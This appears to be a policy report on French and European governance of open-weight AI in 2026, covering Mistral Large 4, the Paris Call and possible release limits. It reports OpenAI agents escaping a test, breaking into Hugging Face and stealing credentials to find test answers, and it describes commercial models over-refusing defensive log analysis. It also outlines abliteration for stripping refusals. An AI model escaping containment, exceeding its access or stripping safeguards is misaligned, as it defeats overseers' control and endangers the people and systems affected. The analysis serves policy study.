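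Stanciuc (2026), in *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch*, reported that the Japanese investor SoftBank had committed up to €75 billion for French data centres, more than a hundred times the government's €655 million. The Next Web's *France to spend €655m on AI and a single chatbot* called the government money a top-up and Mistral its most obvious beneficiary. Lescure told deputies that next year's budget would deal with the prime minister's announcements, but Boero noted that the money is hard to find in the bill. None of the spending headings announced in 2026 is specifically for open models, whereas in 2023 the government had set aside €40 million specifically for open "digital commons".

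Lecornu promised all public employees a "sovereign" AI assistant. According to Xinhua's *La France va doter ses agents publics d'un outil d'IA "souverain" (PM)* (2026), it can hold conversations, transcribe and analyse documents, and write text. Boursorama's *Fonction publique* (2026) reported that, after a trial with 10,000 people, the government opened it to about a million state employees. That is well under half of the state's 2.6 million employees, a total given by Maddyness.

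The state inspectors Letier, Mercier and colleagues (2026) wrote that up to 40% of public employees may have been using AI tools without any official rules, and warned of risks to data security and to the reliability of decisions. Imperatrice (2026) reported in *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires* that the government now bars state employees from using ChatGPT and requires them to use a French model instead.

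That French model was not open, at least during the trial. The Ministère de l'économie's *Convention de délégation de gestion* (2025), signed in November 2025, provided for the state to test Mistral's "proprietary" models until June 2026. The assistant would use the commercial model Mistral Medium 3 or a more capable one, on dedicated servers of the French cloud company Outscale with a security qualification from the cybersecurity agency ANSSI. A few weeks after the signing, Mistral released Mistral Large 3 under a permissive licence, so an open French alternative existed by the time of the wider launch. The government hasn't made clear which model the assistant uses now. In a written question to the Assemblée nationale, a deputy complained that the government hadn't disclosed where it hosts the assistant, and that Mistral's main investors were not European.

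The choice is defensible. A closed model on French servers keeps official data in the country and is beyond the US government's direct control, and a ministry may prefer to have a supplier maintain the model. But a closed model doesn't give the state the independence from suppliers that French officials attribute to open models. If Mistral changed its prices, dropped the model or sold itself to a foreign company, the state would have only the rights in its contract.

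### The break-in at Hugging Face

Open weights had their clearest practical success that summer after the break-in at Hugging Face. Between 9 and 13 July, the OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test uploaded a malicious data set that made one of Hugging Face's machines run their code. They then stole passwords and other credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend.

Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions, which meant sending large numbers of real attack commands to a model. The company first tried commercial models, but the providers' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and so blocked the requests, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It then downloaded GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. The analysis took hours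 instead of days, and the stolen credentials in the log were never sent outside the company.

Anthropic's Opus and Fable were the models that refused much of the work, according to Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. The attackers, which included an unreleased OpenAI model, were looking for the answers to their test. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had brought Fable back with a filter that blocked more harmless requests than before. Its previous filter was already very cautious, so the American order may not have caused the refusals, but it made Fable more likely to refuse.

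Fortune (2026) noted that the company's use of a Chinese model attracted even more attention than the attack. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, presented it as a sign of how entangled the two countries' AI industries are. Sacks concluded that American companies should stop restricting their models on tasks that Chinese models don't refuse. Hugging Face more narrowly advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, and said this was no argument against safeguards on commercial models.

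Hugging Face's restraint was justified. GLM-5.2 was useful because no provider could refuse the request, and an attacker who downloads it gets the same benefit. The incident doesn't show whether attackers or defenders gain more. The attackers here were closed models that their developer had failed to contain, so the incident isn't evidence that open models are dangerous either.

Other remedies might have worked as well. The table compares three, for a French organisation that had prepared in advance.

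| Remedy | Against a cut-off like June's | Against refusals like July's |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded open weights | Keep working, though weaker than Fable 5 | Worked for Hugging Face |
| Closed French model on French servers | Keeps working if the French supplier does | Works only if the supplier relaxes its filters |
| "Trusted partner" access to American models | Depends on Washington keeping its promise | Probably works, since Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards for defenders |

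Only open weights cover both cases without anyone's permission, which is a substantial advantage in an emergency. But running a large model takes powerful machines and engineers who know how to use them. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, according to Forkast, and at one byte each they fill 744 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. Hugging Face had both the machines and the engineers. A town hall or small hospital would probably have to hire them and would then depend on the supplier.

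GLM-5.2 has the permissive MIT licence, so in the G7's terms it is "Open Weights AI", the same tier as Mistral Large 3. Hugging Face could have downloaded the French model just as freely, and hasn't explained why it turned to the Chinese company Z.ai's model in July 2026. Its copy of GLM-5.2 will keep working whatever Z.ai or the Chinese government decides, but Hugging Face will need someone to publish a better model when attackers improve.

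## October and November 2026: Mistral Large 4 and the Paris Call for AI safety

On 29 October 2026 Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 4, its largest model so far. Eleven days later its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, signed the Paris Call, an AI safety declaration agreed by governments and companies that Emmanuel Macron had brought together. In it, developers acknowledged that people remove the safeguards from models and that this is a risk worth addressing.

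### Large 4 and its rivals

Large 4 has about a trillion parameters and uses 52 billion of them for each token. Mistral trained it in France on a 10-megawatt cluster of about 3,800 Nvidia chips. Pierre Stock, the company's vice president of science, called the cluster "a fraction of what all the competitors use" (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). Selected partners could use a preview from 6 October through a service that Mistral moderated. From 29 October, anyone could download the weights from Hugging Face.

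Large 4 closed most of the gap with the best Chinese open models, at least in programming. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of AI agents that write and run code, it scored 41%, level with GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. It narrowly led all open models on another index of coding agents, and used 47% fewer tokens per task than GLM-5.3. But the best American models remained well ahead, with Anthropic's closed Mythos 5.1 scoring 60.9% on Terminal-Bench. Large 4 may be expensive to run, since the evaluation company Artificial Analysis found that the preview cost more than four times as much per task as open models of similar ability.

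The preview had scored only 28% on Terminal-Bench. Stock attributed the improvement to three more weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from feedback on the results. That much improvement makes the preview less useful as a safety measure. The Code of Practice, which Mistral signed, lists a period of restricted access as one possible safeguard before a developer publishes weights. Mistral's partners had 23 days with a noticeably weaker model than the public received, so tests of the preview alone would have understated what the final version could do. Carefully chosen partners are also unlikely to try anything malicious.

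A company or government with a similar cluster could also choose any tasks and train Large 4 on them for another three weeks, without telling Mistral. Ideally, a developer testing a model before release would allow for this, but it is hard to know how much improvement to expect.

Once the weights are public, moderation is up to whoever runs the model. In August, Mistral AI had released Shieldstral, a three-billion-parameter model that screens content for safety and outperforms others up to seven times its size. A bank could use it to filter customers' questions and Large 4's answers, but someone who wants to misuse Large 4 won't install it.

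Stock gave Nolan three reasons for companies to choose an open French model. The first was continuity, which he said customers in finance, manufacturing and health care requested most. They remembered losing Anthropic's models in June, and he argued that once weights are public "it's impossible to cut off access". The second was cyber defence, where closed models sometimes refuse legitimate work. He called Large 4 the best open-weight model for cybersecurity. The third was distrust of Chinese models, which might face export controls or contain hidden behaviour that leaks a company's secrets.

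The first argument is right about the weights, but fewer customers can benefit than Stock implied. At one byte per parameter, Large 4 fills about a terabyte of memory, a third more than the Chinese model that Hugging Face used in July, so most customers would have to rent access from a host, which can cut them off. An export ban on Chinese models wouldn't disable copies that companies already have. Hidden behaviour is a more serious worry. Outsiders can look for it when the weights are public, although they may not find it, and the same is true of a French model.

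### Is Large 4 above the systemic-risk threshold?

By the Commission's formula, a model with 52 billion active parameters reaches the AI Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations at:

10^25 ÷ (6 × 52 × 10^9) ≈ 32 trillion tokens

Mistral's previous flagship, Large 3, would have crossed the threshold at about 41 trillion tokens. The company's legal site lists it as an ordinary "General Purpose AI Model" (Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3.0*), so Mistral presumably thinks it stayed below. If Mistral trained Large 3 on more than 32 trillion tokens and used at least as many for Large 4, Large 4 is above the threshold.

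The cluster allows a second estimate that doesn't depend on the number of tokens, but does depend on the type of chip. Ten megawatts shared among 3,800 chips is about 2.6 kilowatts each, including servers, networking and cooling. Mistral trained Large 3 on about 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips, according to The Decoder's *Paris-based Mistral releases Large 3, a major new open-source AI model*. An H200 normally needs well under 2 kilowatts on that basis, so the new cluster probably uses Nvidia's later Blackwell generation. A Blackwell chip can perform about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second at the numerical precision developers often use for training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so a reasonable assumption is that they reach 35% of that speed:

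3,800 × (2.25 × 10^15) × 0.35 ≈ 3.0 × 10^18 operations per second

10^25 ÷ (3.0 × 10^18) ≈ 3.3 million seconds, or about 39 days

Models like Large 4, which use only some of their parameters for each token, often use the chips less efficiently, so the table includes a lower utilization figure. It also includes the older chip in case the guess about Blackwell is wrong.

| Chip | Days to reach 10^25 at 35% of top speed | Days at 20% |
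|---|---|---|
| Blackwell (2.25 × 10^15 operations per second) | 39 | 68 |
| H200 (about 10^15) | 88 | 154 |

Mistral previewed Large 4 ten months after releasing Large 3, so the cluster could have reached the threshold under any of these assumptions if it ran for enough of that time. Mistral also trains smaller models and runs experiments, so it wouldn't have used every chip for Large 4 throughout.

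Training data is probably a tighter limit than the chips, but 32 trillion tokens is no longer unusual. Training Large 4 on 36 trillion, the Commission's largest example, would take 1.1 × 10^25 operations. The law also counts later training meant to improve a model, including reinforcement learning. If Mistral used the whole cluster for the extra three weeks in October, at 20% of top speed, that added about 3 × 10^24 operations, nearly a third of the threshold. About 22 trillion tokens of ordinary training would then have been enough to cross it.

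Large 4 is therefore probably above 10^25, though someone who assumed less data and a cluster busy with other work could reasonably disagree. Mistral knows from its training logs. If the model is above the threshold, the company should have notified the Commission within two weeks of knowing that it would cross, which was probably before the preview. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models in this tier, so outsiders should eventually learn how the Commission classified Large 4.

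Mistral could accept that Large 4 crossed the threshold and still argue that it isn't among the most advanced models, citing the 20-point gap with Mythos 5.1. Mistral's advertising would weaken that argument, because the company has told customers that Large 4 is at the frontier of open models and the best of them for cybersecurity. The Commission would also have to consider that a weaker open model can be riskier than a stronger closed one, since nobody can withdraw an open model after its release.

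Raising the threshold to 10^26 operations, as France has sought, would end the dispute, because Large 4 would have needed about 320 trillion tokens to reach it. Even at the faster speed, the cluster would have taken more than a year to process that many tokens.

### The licence

Mistral released Large 3 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence (Mistral AI, *Introducing Mistral 3*, 2025). Large 4's licence restricts hosting firms' right to run the model on their own servers and sell access to it.

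The restriction makes commercial sense because Mistral paid for the training, and under Apache 2.0 a large American cloud company could sell access to Large 4 more cheaply than Mistral without paying it anything. But the restriction almost certainly disqualifies the model from the AI Act's open-source exemption. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence isn't open if some commercial uses require separate permission. Mistral probably couldn't keep the exemption by arguing that only resellers face limits and that a hospital or a bank can still download the model, change it and use it in its business. Meta's Llama licence fails the same test, and Mistral's restriction affects many more firms than Meta's.

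Losing the exemption won't hurt Mistral much. If Large 4 is below the threshold, the company has to prepare technical documentation for the AI Office and for businesses that build on the model. It already offers a documentation file for Large 3, though that model's permissive licence would probably have excused it from most of this work. If Large 4 is above the threshold, it would not have qualified for the exemption under any licence. The number of training operations matters far more than the licence because it determines whether Mistral has to test for severe risks.

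Under the terms the G7 ministers adopted in May 2026, Large 4 is "Weights Available AI", the lowest of four tiers, which also includes Llama. Large 3 was one tier higher, so the leading French developer moved its best downloadable model down a tier exactly five months after France won agreement on these terms. Mistral also told new users to choose Large 4 instead of Large 3, which it marked as deprecated from 31 October (Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3* (2025)). Anyone who has the Large 3 weights can keep using them under the old licence.

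The limits on hosting matter most to organisations that can't run a terabyte-sized model themselves. Under Apache 2.0 they could choose among competing hosts and move if one raised its prices, but for Large 4 they can choose only among hosts that Mistral allows to sell it. This weakens the argument that open weights free customers from their supplier, though the argument still holds for customers who can run the model on their own machines.

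### The September call that France didn't sign

At Evian in June, Macron had said that democracies should agree on common standards for frontier models and that ministers would finish the work in September. But the main initiative that month came from Finland. On 21 September, during the annual gathering of leaders at the UN, the office of Finnish President Alexander Stubb published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its signatories were worried by recent cases of capable AI systems getting around test safeguards and exploiting vulnerabilities.

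Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission backed the Paris Call and called for mandatory testing, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). They wanted frontier models to stay under human direction and control, and asked for more transparency from companies, safety tests before deployment and independent evaluations. They also proposed to examine an international oversight mechanism, which could set common standards and help countries share information about incidents.

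Germany, Spain, the Netherlands, Canada and Australia signed, but France did not, as Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* pointed out. Britain, Japan, India, South Korea, the United States and China did not sign either. The article rightly cautions that declining to sign isn't the same as opposing the principle. Anne Le Hénanff, the French minister for AI, had not commented. France may have objected to mandatory tests or preferred to lead its own declaration. The second explanation is somewhat more likely, because France cited the Finnish text approvingly in the Paris Call seven weeks later.

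French leaders treated AI as urgent that autumn. The UN Security Council discussed it on 23 September, and *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026) presents the French foreign minister's reflections on the discussion. On 14 October Macron devoted a whole defence council to AI, ranking it with nuclear matters and space, according to *Emmanuel Macron place l'IA au rang du nucléaire et de l'espace* (Loupia, 2026). French law moved more slowly. Loupia notes that new cybersecurity duties for companies depended on a bill that the National Assembly had not yet debated in full session, almost two years after the EU's deadline.

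### Who met and who signed

The meeting took place on Monday 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference on international cooperation. About 50 people took part at the Élysée or by video. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026), they included heads of state and government, researchers, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith of Microsoft. Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) reported beforehand that Macron was inviting European specialists as part of a programme called Global Tech Thinkers.

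Ten companies signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The first civil-society signatories were Yoshua Bengio's organisation LawZero, the safety groups SaferAI and AI Safety Connect, and the French foreign-policy institute Ifri. Nicolas Miailhe, who had argued in 2023 that Europe's AI economy needed trust as well as investment, signed for AI Safety Connect.

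It is harder to say which governments signed. The Canadian government listed six governments that evening and said others could still join (Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026)). The Dutch government listed nine the next day in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The Élysée's list had twelve by then, according to Technomedia's *Appel de Paris* (2026).

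| List | Governments | Companies | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime Minister of Canada, 9 November | 6: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | 10 | 4 |
| Government.nl, 10 November | 9: the same six, plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom | 9, without Sakana AI | None listed |
| Élysée, as reported by Technomedia, 10 November | 12, including Kenya but not Japan or the United Kingdom | 10 | 7 |

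Later signatures explain most of the differences, but not the disagreement about Japan and Britain, which both took part in the meeting. The Élysée was collecting the signatures, so its list is probably more reliable. Britain was still interested in the subject, since it wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026).

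The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions, but the United States didn't sign. Neither did China, Google, Meta or Elon Musk's xAI. The three companies had all made safety commitments at Seoul in 2024.

None of the ten companies is Chinese. These are the most important absences for open models, because Chinese laboratories make the most widely used open-weight models. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot have therefore made no commitments under the Paris Call, and a French hospital or a criminal can download their models as easily as Mistral's.

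### First commitment: a common framework for evaluation

The signatories first commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They want shared technical standards and test methods that keep up with what models can do. The framework focuses on misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on risks from more autonomous or misaligned models, including loss of control. Existing groups, such as the international network of AI evaluation institutes, would help make results comparable between countries.

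They also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold test protocols, benchmarks, risk assessments and stress test results.

This list of risks is a considerable change for France, which had left weapons and loss of control out of its own summit's declaration in February 2025. Bengio's signature also reflects the change.

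A shared framework could work particularly well for open models. Outside testers can examine a model with public weights without the developer's permission, and others can repeat their tests on exactly the same file, whereas a closed model may have changed by the time somebody tries to check a result. However, testing after publication can only warn people about the model. To influence the release, testers have to examine the model beforehand, including versions with the refusals removed, because people will make such versions soon after publication.

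Publishing results is also riskier when a model is open. If evaluators found that a downloadable model could seriously help attackers, publishing the finding would point attackers to it. The exception for sensitive findings presumably covers this case, but using it would keep the most important results out of the public repository.

### Second commitment: responsibility

The second commitment concerns responsibility, which depends on each actor's role. Signatories promise to comply strictly with rigorous safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, under their oversight and with competent independent evaluation. Governments recognise that, to protect victims and give companies legal certainty, the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including when harm crosses borders.

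Developers of frontier models commit to:

- disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks
- support evaluations by qualified independent experts, where this is appropriate and proportionate to the risk
- have ways to shut down operations "within their control", including during training and internal use

They also recognise the importance of continuous risk management, monitoring of new capabilities, rigorous internal testing, and reporting lines that protect their researchers. They promise to work on clear governance with adequate resources and independent oversight.

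The signatories would presumably accept the Commission as the competent authority for general-purpose models in the European Union. If so, Mistral has promised to obey a law there that already binds it. The promise means more in countries without such a law, once they adopt standards.

Responsibility for damage is the hardest part to apply to open weights. Suppose Mistral publishes a model, a stranger removes its refusals and uploads the result, and someone else uses it to attack a hospital in another country with computing power from a hosting firm. All four contributed to the harm. The signatories say responsibility depends on role, which is sensible, but they don't say how to divide it. Governments could make the developer partly liable for changes it should have foreseen. That would encourage testing before release, but it would worry small developers who can't insure against a very large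 claim. The EU has no law on AI liability, since the Commission gave up its proposal for one in 2025.

### What developers can shut down

The shutdown promise attracted the most attention, and it matters for closed models. If one of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test again, the company would need to stop it quickly. The promise also covers open developers before they publish their models. Mistral had the only copies of Large 4 during training and the preview, so it could have stopped them all.

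After 29 October, Mistral could switch off only its own service. A developer can't build a reliable off switch into model weights. It could require the software that runs the model to check for permission first, but anyone with the weights could use different software. The signatories avoided this problem by limiting their promise to operations "within their control". They can honestly make that commitment, but a developer can meet it fully while thousands of copies keep running.

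Mistral may have a little more control over Large 4 than over its earlier open models, because of the licence. If hosting firms need Mistral's permission to sell access, it could require them to agree to stop when asked. The restriction that takes Large 4 out of the open-source tiers could therefore also serve as a partial shutdown mechanism. It would affect people who rent access, including misusers without their own machines, but not a government, a well-funded criminal group, or a host that ignored the licence.

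Developers can also limit what leaves their control by choosing what to publish. At Seoul, Mistral and others promised not to deploy a model whose risks they couldn't reduce enough. That promise is the one that matters for open models, because withholding a model is the only way to stop everyone from using it. The Paris Call cites the Seoul commitments as groundwork but doesn't repeat this one. Technomedia observes that the Call's added value is to make the companies' self-assessments comparable.

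### The clause on open weights

The Paris Call mentions open models once, in its second commitment. Developers acknowledge the risk from "the removal or circumvention of safeguards, including abliteration", and the importance of addressing it while preserving the benefits of open-weight development for research, innovation and safety.

Abliteration removes a model's refusals using little compute. Somebody runs the model on requests it refuses and requests it answers, and compares its internal activity on the two sets. The difference often lies largely along a single direction, which they can then remove from the weights. The model stops refusing and keeps most of its other abilities.

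The clause is short but more specific about the risks of open models than the 2025 summit declaration or the G7 text. Mistral, Hugging Face and Black Forest Labs all have a stake in open weights, and all three signed it even though it names the technique people use to remove their models' safeguards. A developer who accepts that others will remove a model's safeguards has much less reason to argue, as Mensch did in 2023, that the law should regulate only how models are used.

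But developers only "acknowledge" this risk, while they "commit" to disclosure and shutdown mechanisms. They don't promise to test a model without its safeguards, to make the safeguards harder to remove, or to withhold weights if they can't. The EU's Code of Practice, which Mistral has already signed, requires safeguards to withstand deliberate attempts to remove them, so the clause is weaker than Mistral's existing commitment, at least for models with systemic risk.

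### Third commitment: warnings

The third commitment is to share information and build early-warning systems. Signatories consider rapid alerts essential to stop failures from spreading, and want to build on existing arrangements for responding to cyberattacks. They see value in agreeing how to classify incidents, and in promptly sharing information about serious cyber incidents, losses of control and other early signs of serious harm. Companies and governments could do this among themselves or with each other. The signatories will also explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Governments commit to secure, confidential channels where whistleblowers with reasonable grounds for concern can report them without fear of retaliation.

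The developer of a closed model often sees an incident first and can correct the model for everybody, whereas the developer of an open model may learn of an attack from news reports. Victims, hosting firms and sites such as Hugging Face, where modified versions circulate, are the most likely to notice. Hugging Face's signature is useful because the company is well placed to report uploads of dangerous variants. An alert about an open model can't lead to a repair of every copy, so it mainly has to give potential targets time to protect their systems.

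### Macron's version and CeSIA's objection

Macron summarised the results in a post that evening, saying that AI involved "real risks to our collective security" and that everyone had made commitments on three priorities: to better assess the risks of the most advanced models, independently and in public; to improve the sharing of alerts after serious incidents; and to hold developers accountable. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* described the priorities in much the same terms.

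He overstated what his own text does. The public will see only the findings that signatories consider non-sensitive, and developers will support independent evaluation only where they find it appropriate. "Everyone" excludes the participants who declined to sign, such as the United States. Still, his priorities match the three commitments, and the French president was telling the public that AI posed real dangers, which had not been his message on the main stage in February 2025.

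CeSIA, the Paris-based safety group, said the Call lacked enforcement power, and Stanciuc noted that the signatories had agreed no shared limits on risk. Philippe Rioux, who writes Technomedia, also found no timetable or sanctions, and asked who could make a company delay a launch if an independent test found a danger.

This criticism is correct, and it is particularly serious for open models. Public embarrassment can push a company that breaks a promise about a closed model to correct the problem, but a company can't recall dangerous weights after publishing them. The governments that promised at Seoul to work on shared limits still haven't agreed on any.

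Defenders of the Call could answer that Europe already has binding rules and that the Call is meant to bring other countries closer to them. They could add that a treaty with sanctions would have taken years and that OpenAI and Microsoft might not have signed it. This defence is partly right, because the AI Act already lets the Commission fine companies, and Canada or Kenya might one day use the shared tests in their own laws. But it is weaker coming from a government that has spent three years trying to soften those binding rules. It also doesn't explain why the signatories left out the Seoul promise not to deploy dangerous models, which had no sanctions and which OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral had already accepted.

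### What followed

On 2 December, the European Commission and seven countries (Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland) launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). The countries will combine public computing capacity with private investment to create a research laboratory, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). The French AI and Digital Council had recommended in June that Europe devote public computing power to frontier research, and EFAI is a larger, more collective version of that idea. The Élysée describes EFAI's purpose as sovereign AI research, and the headline doesn't mention openness.

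On the same day, the Élysée published a separate "Paris call" on European technological leadership and competitiveness.

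## Which limits on open models France could accept

In the Paris Call, governments and companies promised to evaluate frontier models, but they didn't agree on what should happen when an evaluation goes badly. For an open model, somebody has to decide that before release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on advanced open-weight models, finds large differences in safety practice between developers and countries, and no commonly adopted standards. CFG gives the example of OpenAI delaying an open-weight release for more safety tests, while DeepSeek and Alibaba published comparable models without presenting equivalent evaluations.

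Governments could choose among at least five limits, from a rule about labels to a ban.

### Honest labels

A labelling rule would make developers state which parts of a model they release and what users may do with them. The G7 countries agreed on a voluntary vocabulary for this in May 2026. In France, CNIL's *Note d’analyse sur les pratiques open source en IA* (2024) had already observed that people called many models "open" although the terms of access differed fundamentally.

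A rule like this would slightly hurt Mistral's marketing, since the company could no longer describe Large 4 simply as open. It would lose significant revenue only if contracts depended on the label. In July 2026 a National Assembly inquiry proposed requiring open source in public contracts by 1 January 2030, according to Theatrum Belli's *Dépendances numériques*. If that rule covered AI models and followed the Open Source Initiative's definition, neither Large 4 nor the more permissive Large 3 would qualify, because Mistral publishes too little about their training. The state would then have to exempt or replace its own assistant for civil servants, which ran on a closed Mistral model during its trial.

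### Documentation and incident reports

A somewhat stronger rule would make every developer of an open model document it and report serious incidents. The AI Act requires incident reports only for models with systemic risk, and it exempts developers of open models without systemic risk from most documentation. France could hardly object in principle to such a rule, because in 2023 it proposed a public model card for every model, and in the Paris Call it endorsed sharing information about serious incidents.

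A rule requiring documentation and incident reports would add work mainly for university groups and small developers, since Mistral already offers a documentation file for Large 3. The state would need staff to read the reports, though ANSSI already does similar work for cyberattacks. The rule would also have to cover hosting firms and sites like Hugging Face, because the developer of an open model hears about few incidents.

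*Attachez vos ceintures*, the July 2026 newsletter of the safety group CeSIA, reports that the Chinese company Moonshot presented Kimi K3 as the largest open-weight model ever and published no safety evaluation of it. A documentation duty could at least have forced the company to say whether it had done one, though such a duty doesn't prevent a dangerous release.

### Independent evaluation before release

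CeSIA complains that nobody can sell a pressure cooker or a bag of cement in Europe without third-party certification, while AI developers assess themselves against risk thresholds they set. The complaint is accurate about the AI Act itself, but companies that sign the Code of Practice normally bring in outside evaluators for their most capable models.

For an open model, a useful evaluation would go roughly like this:

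1. The developer gives the evaluators the final weights, not an earlier preview.
2. They remove the model's refusals and train it further on dangerous tasks, as an attacker might.
3. They measure how much more people can do with it than with tools they could already download.
4. They send the results to a regulator before anyone else can get the weights.

CeSIA would like the AI industry to learn from aviation, where the rules require any failure that could destroy a large aircraft to have a probability below one in a billion per flight hour. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for a language model. Evaluators could report what they got the model to do, but a determined user might get it to do more. The tests are still worth running, but claims about what a certificate shows should be modest.

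Mistral could afford evaluations of its models. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told the inquiry under oath in May that the company was spending €1 billion on research and development this year, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026). Even a €5 million evaluation, which is a generous guess, would be 0.5% of that. Delay would hurt Mistral more, because it published Large 4 about eleven months after Large 3, and a three-month wait would take up over a quarter of the time between flagship models. The state is short of evaluators, since INESIA is small and ANSSI is still looking for outside advice on its methods.

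France has come close to accepting compulsory evaluation. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), it agreed on "the absolute necessity of implementing rigorous evaluation standards". But developers promised to support outside evaluation only where appropriate, and France didn't sign the September appeal for mandatory tests. It would probably accept compulsory evaluation if French bodies could do the work and the results were advisory, but it would find it much harder to give the evaluators a veto.

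### A capability threshold

Under a capability threshold, developers would keep a model's weights private once tests showed that it could, for example, break into well-defended networks or help a novice make a biological weapon. They could still sell access to the model. The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations is based instead on the computing power used to train a model. Developers of models above it must do tests and paperwork, but they can still publish the weights.

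A lot depends on whether governments would set a relative or an absolute threshold. A relative threshold would let developers publish any model no more dangerous than those people can already download. Large 4 would probably pass, at least for hacking, because it is about as good at programming as the Chinese model GLM-5.3. But a series of releases, each only slightly more dangerous than the last, could lead to a level of danger nobody would have accepted at the start. An absolute threshold would avoid this, but it would stop French developers from publishing models that are no more dangerous than Chinese ones already in circulation.

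A fixed capability limit at the level of Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 would not affect Mistral now, judging by the 20-point gap on Terminal-Bench. But CFG put Mistral six to twelve months behind the leaders even before Large 4, so the limit could affect the company within about a year. In The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France against letting Anthropic's Mythos scan military*, Mensch claims that Mistral's models could find the same vulnerabilities as Mythos. He was arguing that the French army shouldn't let Mythos scan its code, and as chief executive he has reasons to overstate what Mistral's products can do. But if he is right, Mistral has since published the weights of a model that would be near or above the limit.

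Mistral wouldn't lose its whole business if it had to stop publishing weights. Mensch told the deputies that it earns money by hosting models and by installing its software on customers' own machines. It can deliver weights to a bank under contract without publishing them. CFG similarly suggests letting approved researchers download frontier models, as biomedical data banks do with their data, or letting them experiment on a secure system without receiving the weights.

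*Si Washington coupe le robinet, on fait quoi ?* (Rakt, 2026) presents Large 4 as a cybersecurity AI that nobody can unplug. This sovereignty argument would still hold for a ministry, hospital or bank approved to hold its own copy of an unpublished model. Small firms, independent researchers and foreigners who didn't get approval would lose out. Each approved copy could also be stolen, and a single leak would be enough to defeat the restriction.

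France agreed at Seoul to work on thresholds, left them out of its own summit's declaration, and still hasn't said where they should be set. Macron's wish at Evian to keep frontier models away from authoritarian regimes implies some limit on releasing them openly, since those regimes can download an open model like anyone else.

### No general-purpose releases at all

The strictest rule would bar companies from releasing general-purpose models, whether as weights or as a service. They could offer only narrow systems, such as ones that transcribe speech, forecast the weather or predict protein shapes.

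There is a serious argument for a rule that restricts the open release of general models but not narrow ones. General models acquire abilities that their developers didn't plan, and users can train in more, so evaluators can never test for everything. Narrow systems would still provide some of what French officials want from AI in health and science. But the rule would also need to cover specialised biology models, which may be dangerous even though they are narrow.

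A full ban on open models would end Mistral in its present form, with about 1,000 employees, a €12 billion valuation and a target of €1 billion in revenue by the end of 2026. It would also deprive state employees of the government's AI assistant and forbid Apertus, the Swiss model behind Current AI's chatbot. A milder version would ban only the publication of weights, but it would still cover small models like Mistral 7B, which add little to what a criminal can do. France has signed nothing that commits it to moving toward such a rule. It would consider one only after a catastrophe, and only if the United States and China adopted it too.

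| Limit | France's record | Likely French answer |
|---|---|---|
| Honest labels | Agreed to a voluntary version in the G7 | Yes |
| Documentation and incident reports | Proposed model cards in 2023; endorsed incident sharing in 2026 | Yes, with relief for small developers |
| Independent evaluation before release | Endorsed in general terms; didn't sign the call for mandatory tests | Probably, without a veto |
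| Capability threshold for weights | Promised at Seoul to work on thresholds; silent about where | Only if Chinese developers face it too |
| No general-purpose releases | Opposed far weaker rules in 2023 | No |

### What France can decide alone

France has the most freedom to set limits as a customer and funder. It could refuse to buy untested models, or make safety tests a condition of France 2030 grants and time on public supercomputers. Mistral sells to several public bodies, so the purchasing rule would affect it.

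Export controls are a less obvious tool. EU law lets a government require licences for exports of dual-use technology that isn't on the common European list, if public security is at stake. France did this in 2024 for quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment. Mensch told the deputies that export controls apply to Mistral's work for the French armed forces and their allies. The government could argue that putting weights on a public website is an export, because people outside Europe can download them. But the rules generally exempt technology in the public domain, and it isn't settled how they would apply to a company that wants to make its technology public. Export controls also wouldn't stop downloads within the EU.

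The July inquiry proposed that the state hold a "golden share" in Mistral, a special share that lets a government veto certain decisions. The share would help against a foreign takeover but probably would not cover a decision to publish weights.

France probably couldn't pass its own general ban on publishing dangerous models. The AI Act sets common rules partly to stop national governments from adding restrictions, and a company could avoid a French ban by publishing from another EU country. The EU treaties leave national security to member states, and the AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for defence or national security. But the government would struggle to argue that these exceptions cover a model Mistral sells to supermarkets.

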